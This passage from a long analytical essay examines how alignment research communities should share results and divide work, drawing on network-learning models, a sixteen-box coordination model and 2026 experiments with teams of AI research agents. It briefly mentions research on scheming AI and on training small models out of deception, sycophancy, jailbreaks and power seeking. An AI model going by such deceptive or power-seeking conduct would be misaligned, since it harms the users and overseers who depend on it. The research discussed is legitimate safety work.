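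Critics say that this leads researchers to agree too soon. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them. (Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behavior from its internal parts.) Other critics, who compare research on scheming AI with the ape-language studies of the 1970s, also warn of groupthink. Researchers in natural language processing complain instead that the newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream venues and so reinvent existing methods. All of this is testimony, some of it from people with rival agendas, and Transformer doesn't count the rediscovered methods.

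If the charge is right, reducing all communication would be a poor remedy. It might slow agreement within the field, but researchers who already know too little about outside work would learn even less. They need more contact with outsiders, though not necessarily more contact in total.

Suppose eight researchers work in two groups of four, and each talks to the other three members of their own group. There are 12 links, and nothing one group learns reaches the other. Now suppose Ann and Ben in the first group stop talking to each other, as do Cai and Dev in the second, and Ann starts talking to Cai, and Ben to Dev. There are still 12 links, and everyone still has three contacts, but a result can now reach all eight people within three steps. If the second group already has a method that the first is about to reinvent, Ann or Ben will probably hear of it. Mason and Watts's experiment, which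 kept the number of links fixed, is evidence for this sort of rearrangement.

Contact with outsiders has drawbacks. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. Outside links can also spread a fashion. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that some academics in natural language processing had taken up mechanistic interpretability because students wanted advisors and funders wanted people to fund. The alignment field had gained outside links, but the outsiders were moving toward its favorite agenda. A link that brings in an unfamiliar method or a well-informed objection adds more variety than one that sends out money and students.

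### The hard case

Supporters of limited communication can reply that alignment may be one of the exceptions. Rosenstock and colleagues found the Zollman effect in small communities that collect little data and compare options that are hard to tell apart. Choosing among alignment agendas looks similar, because a decisive experiment may take months, and tests on current models may barely distinguish a method that will work on much more capable systems from one that will fail.

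Experimental support also comes from a task close to real research. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, ran 16 competitions in which data scientists tried to improve statistical models while sharing solutions through different networks. Groups whose networks spread information less efficiently consistently found better solutions. Participants adopted a solution only if it beat their own, which is close to the kind of copying that Barkoczi and Galesic found to favor slow networks.

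Slower communication doesn't help on every hard problem. Herrmann and colleagues simulated groups of 100 agents on landscapes ranging from very smooth (easy problems) to extremely rugged (hard ones). They compared a fully connected network with a line, in which information spreads as slowly as possible. The line found the best solution more often on problems of intermediate difficulty. On the hardest problems the difference faded, probably because one agent's discovery gave the others little help in finding the best solution. If alignment is that hard, how researchers are connected may hardly matter.

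The stakes in the bandit model raise another problem for the reply. When the success rates are 0.501 and 0.5, a community that settles on the wrong treatment loses one cure per thousand patients. An eight-percentage-point lower chance of choosing correctly therefore means about eight fewer cures per 100,000 patients on average. The agents have the most trouble choosing between options when the choice matters least, because they learn from the same outcome that matters.

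Two alignment methods might catch deception at nearly the same rate in today's models, even though only one would keep working in a system capable of doing great damage. The evidence would then be as noisy as in Zollman's standard case, and a mistake could be disastrous. This is the best version of the reply in defense of independence. The simulations cannot settle it, because their agents eventually learn from ordinary trials which option is better. If present tests carry no information about future systems, isolated teams won't find the right method either.

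### What would have to be measured

Several teams could estimate how noisy the choice is by independently running the same test of the same methods. If their results for one method differ by more than the typical gap between methods, a single study should not end an agenda, and the Zollman effect becomes a real concern. It would also help to know how many independent test results funders will have for an agenda when they next decide whether to renew it. Counting researchers would overstate this number, because ten teams that use the same test set share its flaws.

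The models also depend on how people respond to what they hear. Researchers could record their credences in the main agendas every few months, along with what they are working on. After a prominent negative result, these records would show who had changed their views, their work, or both. Transformer mentions that Google DeepMind decided to pull back from some of its mechanistic interpretability research. Such records could show whether people elsewhere left the topic after studying DeepMind's results or simply because DeepMind had pulled back, and whether enough stayed to keep testing it.

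Insularity is easier to measure, for example by the share of citations and coauthors from outside the field. Specialists in neighboring fields could also read a random sample of safety papers and mark the methods they already knew.

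## The case for sharing results and assigning different work

In the bandit model, researchers do different work only while they believe different things, so limiting communication preserves variety by keeping each of them partly ignorant. Rosenstock and colleagues preferred to let everyone see all the results while some researchers go on testing options that look worse. To make sure this happens, a funder or research leader can give each team an assigned direction, which is a line of research to start with that differs from the other teams'. Supporters of this approach agree that a field needs variety but want to get it by dividing up the work openly.

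### Sixteen boxes

*The Shared Discovery Paradox* (Nakajima, 2026) uses a toy model to separate what people know from what they do. One of sixteen boxes holds a prize. Each of eight searchers gets a private clue naming one box. A clue is right 20 percent of the time and otherwise equally likely to name any of the other fifteen boxes. The searchers then open one box each at the same time, and the group succeeds if anyone finds the prize.

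If each searcher follows their own clue, the group fails only when all eight clues are wrong. The probability of that is 0.8^8, or about 0.168, so the group succeeds 83.2 percent of the time. If they instead pool their clues and all open the box that the most clues point to, that box is right 38.3 percent of the time, nearly twice as often as a single clue. But since all eight open the same box, the group also succeeds only 38.3 percent of the time, less than half as often as when they search separately.

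A coordinator can use the same pooled clues to send the searchers to the eight most promising boxes, one each. The group then succeeds 85.9 percent of the time. Even a coordinator with no clues succeeds half the time by sending the searchers to any eight of the 16 boxes, one each.

| Rule | Different boxes opened, on average | Chance that a given searcher is right | Chance that the group succeeds |
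|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone opens the pooled favorite | 1 | 38.3% | 38.3% |
| Eight different boxes, no clues | 8 | 6.3% | 50% |
| Everyone follows their own clue | 6.2 | 20% | 83.2% |
| Eight best boxes from the pooled clues | 8 | 10.7% | 85.9% |

The best rule for the group gives each searcher only about a one-in-nine chance of being right. A researcher whose next job depends on her own results would rather work on the option that the pooled results favor.

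The coordinator finds the prize only 2.7 percentage points more often than searchers who follow private clues. Eight clues name at most eight boxes, so the coordinator can cover every named box and gains only by moving searchers whose clues agree. When all eight clues are wrong, which happens with probability 0.168, they name between six and seven boxes on average. That leaves one or two searchers to try the nine or ten unnamed boxes, and they find the prize about one time in six, which adds just under 0.03 to the overall chance of success. So if researchers have independent evidence, leaving them alone works almost as well as coordinating them.

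Coordination is worth much more when the clues share a source. In a second version of the model, each searcher copies one common clue with probability c. At c = 0.5, searchers following their private clues succeed 65.5 percent of the time, and the coordinator succeeds 76.8 percent of the time. At c = 0.95, the figures are 26.2 and 59.8 percent. Alignment researchers who read the same posts probably copy one another's clues to some degree. Nakajima suggests estimating the amount of copying from how often people propose the same thing. In the model, eight searchers name an average of 6.2 different boxes when their clues are independent and 1.4 when c is 0.95. This estimate would need care with real researchers, because they may also agree when the evidence is good.

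### Why random explorers don't help

In the sixteen-box model with independent clues, a group that tries to avoid too much agreement by telling a few members to ignore the evidence and search at random is less likely to find the prize. A searcher who opens a random box has a 1-in-16 chance of finding it, while one who follows a clue has a 1-in-5 chance. Replacing one of the eight clue-followers with a random explorer lowers the group's success rate to 1 − 0.8^7 × 15/16, or 80.3 percent. Nakajima reports that the best number of random explorers is zero. The coordinator sends spare searchers to boxes that no clue names only after covering every box that a clue names.

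A funder who wants variety should therefore look for applicants who have a different reason for what they propose, because being unusual adds little value by itself. But this advice depends on the clues being independent. If all eight searchers had the same clue and followed it, they would succeed 20 percent of the time. Moving seven of them to seven other boxes would raise that to 0.2 + 7 × 0.8/15, or 57.3 percent, even though those seven would have no clue favoring the boxes they searched.

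Deference also lowers the group's success rate in this model, from 83.2 to 79.1 percent when one searcher ignores her own clue and opens the pooled favorite. Someone's clue already points to that box, so her switch adds no new box to the group's search and may remove one.

The model simplifies research in ways that make agreement look especially harmful. It has only one round. With more rounds, a group that agrees on a favorite could open the next-best box each time, and after eight rounds it would have opened the same eight boxes that the coordinator covers at once. Agreement would slow the group down, whereas in the bandit model the group can lose the better option for good. Opening a box also settles whether the prize is inside, but few experiments settle whether an alignment agenda will work. Like the Zollman effect, the problem arises when evidence is scarce. As evidence accumulates,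 the pooled favorite becomes almost certain to be right and the problem disappears.

### Many sources of variety

*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (Smaldino, Moser, Pérez Velilla and colleagues, 2024) reviews six families of models, including bandits, landscapes and evolving populations. It argues that anything that makes a group keep a variety of solutions for longer will improve the one it finally settles on, though the group will take more time to settle. Sparse networks, a wider range of starting beliefs, stubbornness and even mistakes in copying all do this. In one landscape model, groups found better solutions as agents became more likely to miscopy each part of a colleague's solution, up to a 50 percent chance, the highest the modelers tried.

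If this is right, simulations in which sparse networks do well are evidence for variety, but not for restricting communication over other ways of getting it. Smaldino and colleagues also warn that the benefits of different mechanisms may not be additive. Several studies found that well-connected networks do better than sparse ones when something else already keeps the group diverse. A field that assigns different work could therefore lose accuracy, as well as time, if it also restricted communication.

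The evidence from human groups is mixed, but some of it favors dividing up the work. In a 2009 meta-analysis of work teams by Joshi and Roh, differences in members' functions within the organization were the only kind of diversity that consistently predicted better performance. This is weaker support for assigning different alignment research than it sounds, because an engineer and an accountant do different jobs on a team, while two alignment teams may be testing rival answers to one question. In a more relevant 2015 experiment by Shore and colleagues, people who could see what their neighbors were trying limited wasteful repetition. The agents in the basic bandit model cannot do this, because they use one another's results only to decide which option is best.

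The principle also rests on assumptions that may not hold in alignment research. In the models, everyone can compare two solutions and agree which is better, and everyone wants the group to succeed. Researchers who disagree about whether an experiment counts as a success might stay divided after the variety has stopped being useful.

### Five ways to avoid settling too early

In *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025) compared five influences on how well a community chooses between theories when the choice is difficult: network density, community size, the strength of prior beliefs, adaptive learning methods, and weak ties (usually occasional links between otherwise separate groups). They concluded that reducing connectivity is only one way to make a community more accurate. They also found that gains in accuracy often require a lot of resources, which is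 important to consider when applying these models to a real community.

In earlier simulations, the same three researchers measured the effects of network density and community size (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo 2024, *Group problem solving*). Agents in communities of 3 to 96 chose between two options, one that succeeds 50 percent of the time and one that succeeds 49 percent. The agents started with weak opinions, as in Zollman's 2010 simulations, but each ran only one trial per period.

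After 2,000 periods, sparser networks did better in communities of up to 8 agents. Communities of 12 or more did best with about 35 percent of the possible links, because in sparser networks the better option did not spread to everyone in time. After 10,000 periods, sparser networks also did better in communities of 12, and the best density for larger communities fell to about 20 percent. Every community was more accurate after the longer run, but that run took five times as many trials, which for a community of 48 agents meant 480,000 instead of 96,000.

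Networks with the same average success rate also differed in risk. With 48 agents, an average of about 80 percent had chosen the better option after 2,000 periods, both in the sparsest network, which had 4 percent of the possible links, and in one with 78 percent. In most runs of the sparse network, roughly that share of agents chose correctly. In the dense network, all the agents were right in about three-quarters of the runs and all were wrong in the rest. A field in which 80 percent of researchers are right still includes people who can correct the others, so a funder might reasonably prefer the sparse network. Assigning a team to the unpopular option would give similar protection against unanimous error without requiring anyone to hide results.

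Sharing can also lead researchers who plan ahead to leave experiments to others, since they benefit from results they did not produce. *Experimentation in Networks* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2024) models agents who can run experiments themselves or learn from their neighbors' successes. As the network gets denser, agents leave more of the experimenting to others, and the community produces less information in total. The agents are best off at an intermediate density. This is a reason to combine sharing with firm commitments about who will run which experiments.

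One result still favors keeping some communication slow. *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* concerns communities in which the best option changes over time. If it changes fast enough, a network with only fast links does little better in the long run than choosing at random, while a network that also has slow links can do much better. New generations of AI models may change which safety methods work, so this result could apply to alignment. A team assigned to keep testing methods that have fallen out of favor might also notice the change, but the result is about slow links and doesn't show that assigning work would do as well.

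### Confirmation bias as a source of variety

In *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?*, Gabriel and O'Connor (2022) tested whether a group can benefit when its members resist unwelcome evidence. They added this resistance to the bandit model from Zollman's 2010 simulations. When an agent sees a colleague's results, it calculates λ, the probability of getting those results if its current beliefs are right. It accepts the results with probability λ^t, where t measures its intolerance. If λ is 0.05, an agent with t = 0.5 accepts the results 22 percent of the time, and one with t = 1 accepts them 5 percent of the time. At t = 0, agents accept everything, as in the ordinary model. Agents always accept their own results, whatever the value of t.

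Groups with a higher t settled on the better option more often, because their members tested both options for longer. They also took longer to agree, sometimes much longer. In a second version, agents threw out every result whose probability fell below a fixed threshold. Many groups then split permanently, because agents who favored the worse option discarded the evidence against it. With a high threshold, fewer agents ended up with correct beliefs.

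An agent with moderate bias still learns from its opponents sometimes, which is enough for the group to eventually agree. Nobody can set the strength of a real researcher's bias so precisely. Gabriel and O'Connor say that a central funder, where one can direct exploration, is a better source of variety than confirmation bias, because scientists can then learn rationally from all the data. They see confirmation bias as more useful in groups that can't coordinate this way.

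### What a real community could use

Wu and O'Connor start with a single gambler facing a bandit problem. A good strategy is to usually play the option that looks best and try the others with a small probability, which can shrink as evidence accumulates. A scientific community could copy this by having a few labs always test the less promising options and report to everyone else. The community would then explore enough even if all its scientists held the same beliefs.

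They then ask which sources of variety a real community could use, and at what cost.

| Source of variety | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Limiting communication | Hard to enforce. It slows learning and conflicts with the norm that scientists share their results. |
| Confirmation bias | Sometimes useful where it already exists, but risky to encourage. |
| A dominant group ignoring marginalized colleagues | Unjust, and the dominant group learns less well. The community should listen to those colleagues instead. |
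| Companies keeping research private | Only the companies benefit, but forcing them to publish might stop them doing the research. |
| Grants for unpopular or exploratory work | Probably effective at little cost, where funders can coordinate. |
| Lotteries among acceptable proposals | Produce variety without a judgment about which theory is best, but cannot guarantee the ideal mix. |

They suggest that professional bodies could slow communication by holding fewer conferences, journals by publishing more slowly, and funders by no longer paying for travel. They suspect that these measures would often do more harm than good, but they make an exception for teams that separately test the same hypothesis and then compare results.

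The entry on companies comes from a model by Wu in which a small group reads everyone's results but does not share its own. The others have less evidence, so they spend longer exploring poor options, and the secretive group learns from their exploration. An AI company that reads outside safety research but keeps its own private would be in that group's position. Its secrecy might keep the rest of the field's work varied for longer, but mainly to the company's benefit.

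Dividing up the work also has drawbacks. Scientists who always test the less promising options will probably get less credit, and Wu and O'Connor think funders might have to compensate them. Labs also cannot change direction at will, because their equipment and expertise tie them to particular questions. It may be cheaper to give long-term grants to labs that already work on an unpopular theory than to persuade other labs to switch. Some tests also do harm. A doctor who believes a treatment is worse should not give it to patients just to keep the field diverse. Alignment researchers can test an unpromising safety method in a laboratory without hurting anyone, but the same objection would apply if they tested it by relying on it in a product that people use.

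### Who would assign the work

This approach assumes a coordinator who has the authority to divide up the work and the judgment to do it well. In the sixteen-box model, the coordinator sees every clue and knows how reliable each one is, and the searchers go where they are told. Wu and O'Connor doubt that such a coordinator could exist in most sciences. Scientists choose their own topics, and they disagree about what the evidence shows. Even with full authority, a coordinator often could not know how to allocate the work.

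The sixteen-box example gives a rough estimate of how often a coordinator can fail before the group would do better without one. Suppose the coordinator sometimes misreads the clues so badly that the assignments are no better than random, and the group then has a 50 percent chance of success. If the searchers' clues are independent, the group would do better following its own clues once such failures happened more than about 8 percent of the time. If the searchers copied a common clue with probability 0.5, that threshold would rise to about 42 percent. The case for central assignment is therefore much stronger in a field where researchers already think alike.

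Random errors do less harm than a coordinator wrongly ruling out an option, which removes it for everybody. When researchers choose for themselves, one person's mistake affects only that person's work. Someone assigning ulcer research in 1955 would have read Palmer's study too, and might well have sent nobody to look for bacteria.

The coordinator could instead follow a rule, such as keeping at least one team on every serious agenda whatever the latest results. That would have protected the bacterial theory if it was on the coordinator's list of agendas. But a list contains only ideas that someone has already had, and it can be hard to tell which are worth keeping. Wu and O'Connor give the example of a drug that does worse than its rival, so doctors stop prescribing and studying it, even though it would have been very beneficial combined with another therapy.

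A lottery needs less judgment. In a typical proposed lottery, reviewers reject the clearly inadequate applications, perhaps accept a few exceptional ones, and draw lots for the rest. This is closer to letting searchers follow their own clues than to sending out random explorers, because each applicant has reasons for the work they propose. It produces little variety if all the applicants have the same clue.

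Rewards could also spread people out without a coordinator. Nakajima considers searchers who see the same pooled clues and split the prize equally if several find it. They have some reason to avoid the crowd, but each chooses without knowing where the others will go. The group opens only 2.7 different boxes on average and succeeds 59.9 percent of the time, well below the 83.2 percent for private clues. If the rules instead reward only a sole finder, every stable arrangement in which each searcher picks a definite box puts one searcher on each of the eight best boxes. The searchers would still need some way to reach such an arrangement. In research, the rule would also give no reward to two teams that independently made the same discovery, and alignment needs that kind of confirmation.

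Alignment does have organizations with some of the coordinator's authority. Wu and O'Connor think that assigning work through grants is most practical in fields with one or a few main funders, and much of the money for AI safety outside the AI companies has come from very few sources. But critics such as Leicht and Hendrycks blame influential funders for making parts of the field too uniform. A funder whose preferences helped create that uniformity might not be good at correcting it, and its grants would not decide what researchers at AI companies work on. Teams of AI agents avoid the problem of authority, since whoever sets up the team can give each agent a different task.

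## Experiments that varied sharing and assignment in teams of AI researchers

Researchers can give a team of AI agents (language models that write code, run experiments and decide what to try next) the same problem again after changing the agents' tasks or their access to one another's results, which nobody can do with a scientific field. Several research groups did this in 2026, two of them with alignment problems. Their experiments test whether a team searches more broadly when its agents are kept apart or when they are given different work.

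### Assigned directions

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave teams of nine agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and the problem imitates this with two language models. A small, weak model labels training examples and makes many mistakes. A larger model then has to learn the task without seeing the correct labels. In the main version, the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

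PGR = (strong model's score − weak model's score) / (strong model's score if trained on correct labels − weak model's score)

If the weak model scores 60 and the strong model would score 80 with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 75 has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own assigned direction, reached 0.97 within five days and cost about $18,000. A second team of nine copies, with no assigned directions, improved much more slowly and finished with a lower score.

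Both teams appear to have had the same access to each other's work. Wen and colleagues describe a forum for findings and a store of shared code as part of the general setup, and the only difference they report between the teams is whether the agents received directions. If access was the same, the comparison varies assignment but not communication, so it directly tests the view that researchers should share results but do different work.

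To measure how varied the work was, they had Claude sort each idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training, data filtering and ensembles. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the families in use at each moment. If a share pᵢ of the agents is working in family i, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is zero when every agent works in the same family and rises as agents spread more evenly over more families. If the entropy is H, then 2^H is the number of equally popular families that would produce the same entropy.

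| How nine agents divide among families | Entropy (bits) | Equivalent number of families |
|---|---|---|
| All nine in one | 0 | 1 |
| Seven in one, one in each of two others | 0.99 | 2.0 |
| Three in each of three | 1.58 | 3 |
| One in each of nine | 3.17 | 9 |

Entropy measures only the spread over whatever families someone has chosen to count. Nine agents with nine useless ideas would score 3.17.

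In the team without directions, entropy soon collapsed as the agents concentrated on a few families of methods, including self-training. The assigned directions prevented this. The error bands on these figures come from resampling the agents within each team, so they show how much the result depends on particular agents, not how much it would vary between teams. There was only one team of each kind.

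The agents also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Five different methods that Wen and colleagues describe in detail scored between 0.62 and 0.93, all far above the human result. If the researchers had assigned only the directions they believed in, they would have missed some methods that worked. This supports having a coordinator cover a list of directions by rule, without first removing those that seem unpromising.

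### Varied ideas that did not stay varied

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) found no benefit from a similar arrangement. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for ways to train small models out of ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to what a user believes) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests). Each method's score was how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score it closed, averaged over several benchmarks.

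The jailbreak experiments compared three kinds of team, with seven teams of each. In one kind, the agents chose their own starting points. In another, all five agents started from the same idea, written by an experienced human researcher. In the third, each agent started from a different human idea. The three kinds did about equally well, though the teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead.

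The different ideas did make the search broader at first. Entropy started at 1.9 bits, against 1.5 for teams that shared one idea, which is the equivalent of 3.7 families against 2.8. Within about 20 methods the difference had gone. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, about what a group of eleven methods scores when ten belong to one family. (These figures cover eleven successive methods at a time, whereas Wen's compare what different agents were doing at one moment, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable.)

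The experiment shows that varied starting ideas may not keep a search varied. It can't show whether lasting variety would have helped, because no team had it.

The form of the directions may explain why the two studies differ. Wen and colleagues gave their agents deliberately vague directions and let them work out the details. During development they also tried having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, which did much worse. The pool was skewed toward self-training, and agents committed to many ideas that sounded good but failed in practice. The human ideas in the jailbreak experiment were also specific, with a training objective, data sources and a procedure for generating the data. Agents had to implement their idea faithfully and build on it, but could switch to another approach that clearly won after a fair trial. They also saw a leaderboard that ranked everyone's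 methods. An agent with a specific proposal can finish testing it quickly and then copy the leader, while an agent with a broad direction still has new things to try.

Assigning directions may also help less when most agents would choose a good method anyway. In another test, Chen and colleagues restricted teams working on sycophancy to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. These teams closed at most 6.0 percent of the gap, compared with 26.4 percent for an unrestricted team. The choice of method mattered, but the unrestricted agents found a good one without being assigned it.

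Chance could also explain the difference, since the weak-to-strong result rests on one team per condition. The jailbreak result rests on seven teams per condition but covers only one failure. The form of the directions still seems the most likely explanation because the development runs give it some direct support, though nobody tested it at full scale. A natural next experiment would give agents broad directions and require them to follow them for the whole run. For human researchers, the equivalent is closer to a long grant for a line of research than to a small grant for one specified experiment.

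### Breadth and results

Across all ten failures, Chen and colleagues found that the breadth of a team's ideas stayed roughly level or fell slightly while its scores kept rising. For a given failure, the agents usually settled on one kind of training. On sycophancy, 98 percent of methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one answer over another. On two failures, the agents switched to a different kind of training around the middle of the run, when the new kind began to score better.

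Teams made about 80 percent of their total improvement in the first quarter of a run, when their ideas were slightly more varied. This is weak evidence that variety helps, because the first improvements are usually the easiest to find.

In a further test, another AI model rejected any proposal it did not find surprising enough. The scores matched or beat those of ordinary runs on both failures tested, with one run for each. The researchers then audited the winning methods by having an AI model try to provoke bad behavior in multi-turn conversations. The unusual method was much safer than the ordinary one on power seeking but less safe on sycophancy. Pushing agents away from their first choice can evidently lead to good methods, though the benchmark score did not show which method would do better in the audit.

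### Taking away the shared results

Chen and colleagues also removed the forum and leaderboard from a team working on sycophancy, so its five agents could no longer see one another's results. The best method then closed 17.1 percent of the gap, compared with 23.3 percent in the usual setup. Each figure comes from a single run, so the drop may not be due to isolation. In the same set of tests, a team without internet access but with a literature review prepared in advance closed 29.4 percent, about six points more than the usual setup. Losing the internet seems unlikely to help, so chance alone might produce a difference of about six points. Chen and colleagues report that repeated runs of one condition varied by more than the gaps between conditions.

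In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) ran a wider set of comparisons with a system in which nine agents form teams, discuss proposals, share all their results and reorganize when progress stalls. They tested the system with parts removed on three biomedical tasks and on the task of improving the training of a small language model.

| Task | No sharing | Shared results, no discussion | Teams fixed in advance, full sharing | Full system |
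|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a drug's effect on a heart channel | 0.853 | 0.819 | 0.807 | 0.867 |
| Predicting communication between cells | 0.435 | 0.908 | 0.628 | 0.924 |
| Predicting how drugs bind to blood proteins | 0.784 | 0.714 | 0.811 | 0.873 |
| Training a language model (lower is better) | 0.9833 | 0.9814 | 0.9833 | 0.9777 |

The full system did best on every task, but each result again comes from a single run. When Gao and colleagues ran the full system three times on the heart-channel task, it averaged 0.853, the same score as the isolated agents. On two of the tasks, agents that could see results but not discuss them did worse than isolated agents. The isolated condition removed communication and also the agents whose job was to analyze results and propose experiments.

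The language-model task gives the clearest view of what isolated agents do. Six agents worked alone, and five of them found the same first improvement within their first two experiments, halving the amount of text processed in each training step. The agents that made further progress ended with different improvements. Isolation thus led to duplicated work at the start and later to variety that the group had no way to combine. Derex and Boyd's partially connected groups could combine different discoveries because players could visit other pairs.

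A single agent that ran all 50 experiments reached 0.9790, better than the best of the six isolated agents that split the same budget. Each of the six had only about eight experiments, too few to build far on its own discoveries.

The fixed teams in the table had full access to one another's results, yet on this task they did no better than isolated agents. When the agents chose their own initial teams and had to keep them, the score improved to 0.9806. When Gao and colleagues copied the starting teams and hypotheses from the successful run and kept them fixed, it reached 0.9794. Three runs of the full system ranged from 0.9777 to 0.9795, so a good fixed assignment may be nearly as good as one that agents can revise. The risk of relying on a coordinator is that a poor assignment loses most of the benefit of sharing.

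What agents share may matter as much as whether they share. Agents in the bandit model see only how often an option succeeded. Wen and colleagues point out that a search program given only a score might abandon a research direction because one training run became unstable, whereas an agent that reads the training log can find and fix the fault, then try again. In Wen and colleagues' development runs, agents did best when each had a full local copy of everyone's findings to browse. Detailed sharing could therefore prevent some of the premature convergence that sharing bare results can cause.

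### Sharing with different roles

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AREAL-RSI*, compared four agents under three arrangements: working alone, sharing their experience, and sharing it while holding different research roles. The agents had to write fast programs for graphics processors, and the researchers timed each finished program. They used four programming tasks and two OpenAI models. One model failed one task under every arrangement, which left seven comparisons.

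| Model and task | Alone (ms) | Sharing (ms) | Sharing with roles (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, task 1 | 5.200 | 4.731 | 4.665 |
| GPT-6 Astra, task 2 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.251 |
| GPT-6 Astra, task 3 | 8.815 | 7.379 | 6.395 |
| GPT-6 Astra, task 4 | 0.482 | 0.479 | 0.473 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, task 1 | 11.944 | 15.633 | 10.498 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, task 2 | 0.523 | 0.593 | 0.392 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, task 4 | 1.766 | 1.579 | 1.407 |

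Sharing alone beat isolation in five of the seven comparisons. In the other two, both with the weaker model, it made the programs 31 and 13 percent slower. Sharing with roles was best in all seven. If the three arrangements were equally good and the comparisons independent, the chance of this result would be about 1 in 2,200. But some margins are tiny, and the researchers report no repeated runs.

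This is the best evidence in these experiments for combining sharing with different work, but it doesn't establish why the combination helped. A role in this system can include knowledge and working procedures as well as a preferred line of research, so the agents with roles may have done better because their instructions were better rather than because the instructions differed from agent to agent. The researchers did not measure how varied the work was.

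They also did not test a team whose agents had different roles but shared nothing, and neither did Wen's or Chen's group. A supporter of limited communication would most want to see this arrangement tested, since it would show whether agents with different assignments still gain from each other's results or merely copy them.

The system's one limit on communication itself is that a leader agent can pass an unsolved problem to only one agent besides the one that reported it. The leader can send well-supported findings to any agent that might use them. Zhou and colleagues worry that news of a failure could draw the whole team into the same uncertain diagnosis. Their rule slows the spread of discouraging results, which cause the harm in Zollman's model, but lets useful discoveries spread. Agents can still look up the public records. The experiment does not separate the effect of this rule from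 that of the rest of the system.

### Networks of language models

Two studies varied which agents could see each other but gave every agent the same task. In *The Weight of Teamwork*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked teams of five agents to find a formula that fits scientific data. Each team made 50 proposals over ten rounds. In one arrangement the agents worked alone, and in the others they were connected in a ring, a star with one agent at the center, or a complete network.

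On 100 problems with a small Qwen model, the ring network had a larger error than isolated agents on 75 and a smaller one on 21. On average its error was about twice as large, although the typical difference was slight. The results for the star and the complete network were too uncertain to show whether either helped or harmed.

The ring produced the least variety, although it is Zollman's standard example of a network that protects variety. Isolated agents proposed a median of 8.5 different kinds of formula per problem, compared with 7 in the complete network, 5 in the star and 2 in the ring. This may be because ring members took turns and each read what the previous one had just written, so one formula could spread to the whole ring in a single round. In the complete network, everyone read the previous round's proposals at the same time. All the agents had the same data from the start,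 so a colleague's message could give them an idea to copy but no new evidence. That makes this experiment closer to a test of deference than of the bandit model.

Shi and colleagues found no consistent link between the number of different formulas and the quality of the one chosen.

Their comparison of networks also depended on the rule for choosing a team's final answer. When they took whichever of the 50 proposed formulas best fit the training data, the complete network and isolated agents did about equally well. When they chose only from the last round, the complete network did clearly worse than isolated agents, apparently because its agents had found good formulas and then moved away from them. A research field could similarly stop working on a good method described in its old papers. Keeping and rechecking abandoned work would protect against this without restricting communication.

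Dividing the 50 proposals among ten isolated agents cut the average error to about a fifth of a single agent's. The single agent in this formula task mostly repeated itself, so fresh starts helped. In the language-model training task, where later improvements built on earlier ones, one agent beat six. Even the ten isolated agents beat simply guessing the average on only 38 of the 100 formula problems, so these results may be weak evidence about stronger models.

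He and colleagues reran Mason and Watts's drilling game with AI agents and found that the agents bunched together whatever the network. By the last round, agents that had started at random points were two or three grid squares apart on average, compared with ten for the people in the original experiment. The agents copied neighbors more often than people did, and their copying was less closely related to how much they earned. By the last round, the network made no detectable difference to the agents' earnings.

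Starting points affected both total earnings and how often groups got close to the maximum. With random starting points, groups found a spot within one point of the maximum in 62 to 76 percent of games, depending on the difficulty of the map, compared with 25 to 54 percent without random starting points.

### Isolated copies of one model are not independent

In the drilling game, 7,677 of the default agents' 7,680 opening choices were the exact center of the map. They had no reason to prefer it, since the best spot was equally likely to be anywhere. The agents chose before seeing anything from one another, so their agreement must have come from the training and instructions the copies shared, not from communication. In the human data, players' first choices were on average 43 squares apart.

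It is less certain that shared training explains why the five isolated agents found the same improvement in the training task. Halving the amount of text per step was a real improvement, and the largest available early on, so agents with different training might have found it too.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Athanor*, saw a similar pattern in a larger project, in which four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 trained a small language model over 104 hours. Within the first hour, all four were building on the same public collection of worked reasoning. They could read each other's records, so some of this may have been copying, but Zhou and colleagues attribute it to the agents' common starting assumptions. The team slightly outscored the developer's own trained version of the model, so early agreement can still lead to a good result. But the agents shared the weakness of rarely checking whether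 the answers in their training data were correct, though they caught problems with its format, length and difficulty.

Such agents still share this common influence when they cannot communicate. They resemble Nakajima's searchers when most of them hold the same clue, which is when a coordinator helps most. Assigned directions may therefore help copies of one model more than they help human researchers who trained in different places. Wen's result is good evidence for how to run a team of identical agents, but it probably overstates what a funder would gain by assigning work to people. It would be more relevant to a field whose researchers had all learned from the same few texts.

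A team could also mix models from different developers. Gao and colleagues replaced Claude with an OpenAI agent on two tasks and got comparable results, but they did not put both agents in one team.

### Shared errors and scored tasks

Assigning different directions does not remove errors that agents have in common. Suppose n agents estimate the same quantity, each with error variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

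σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

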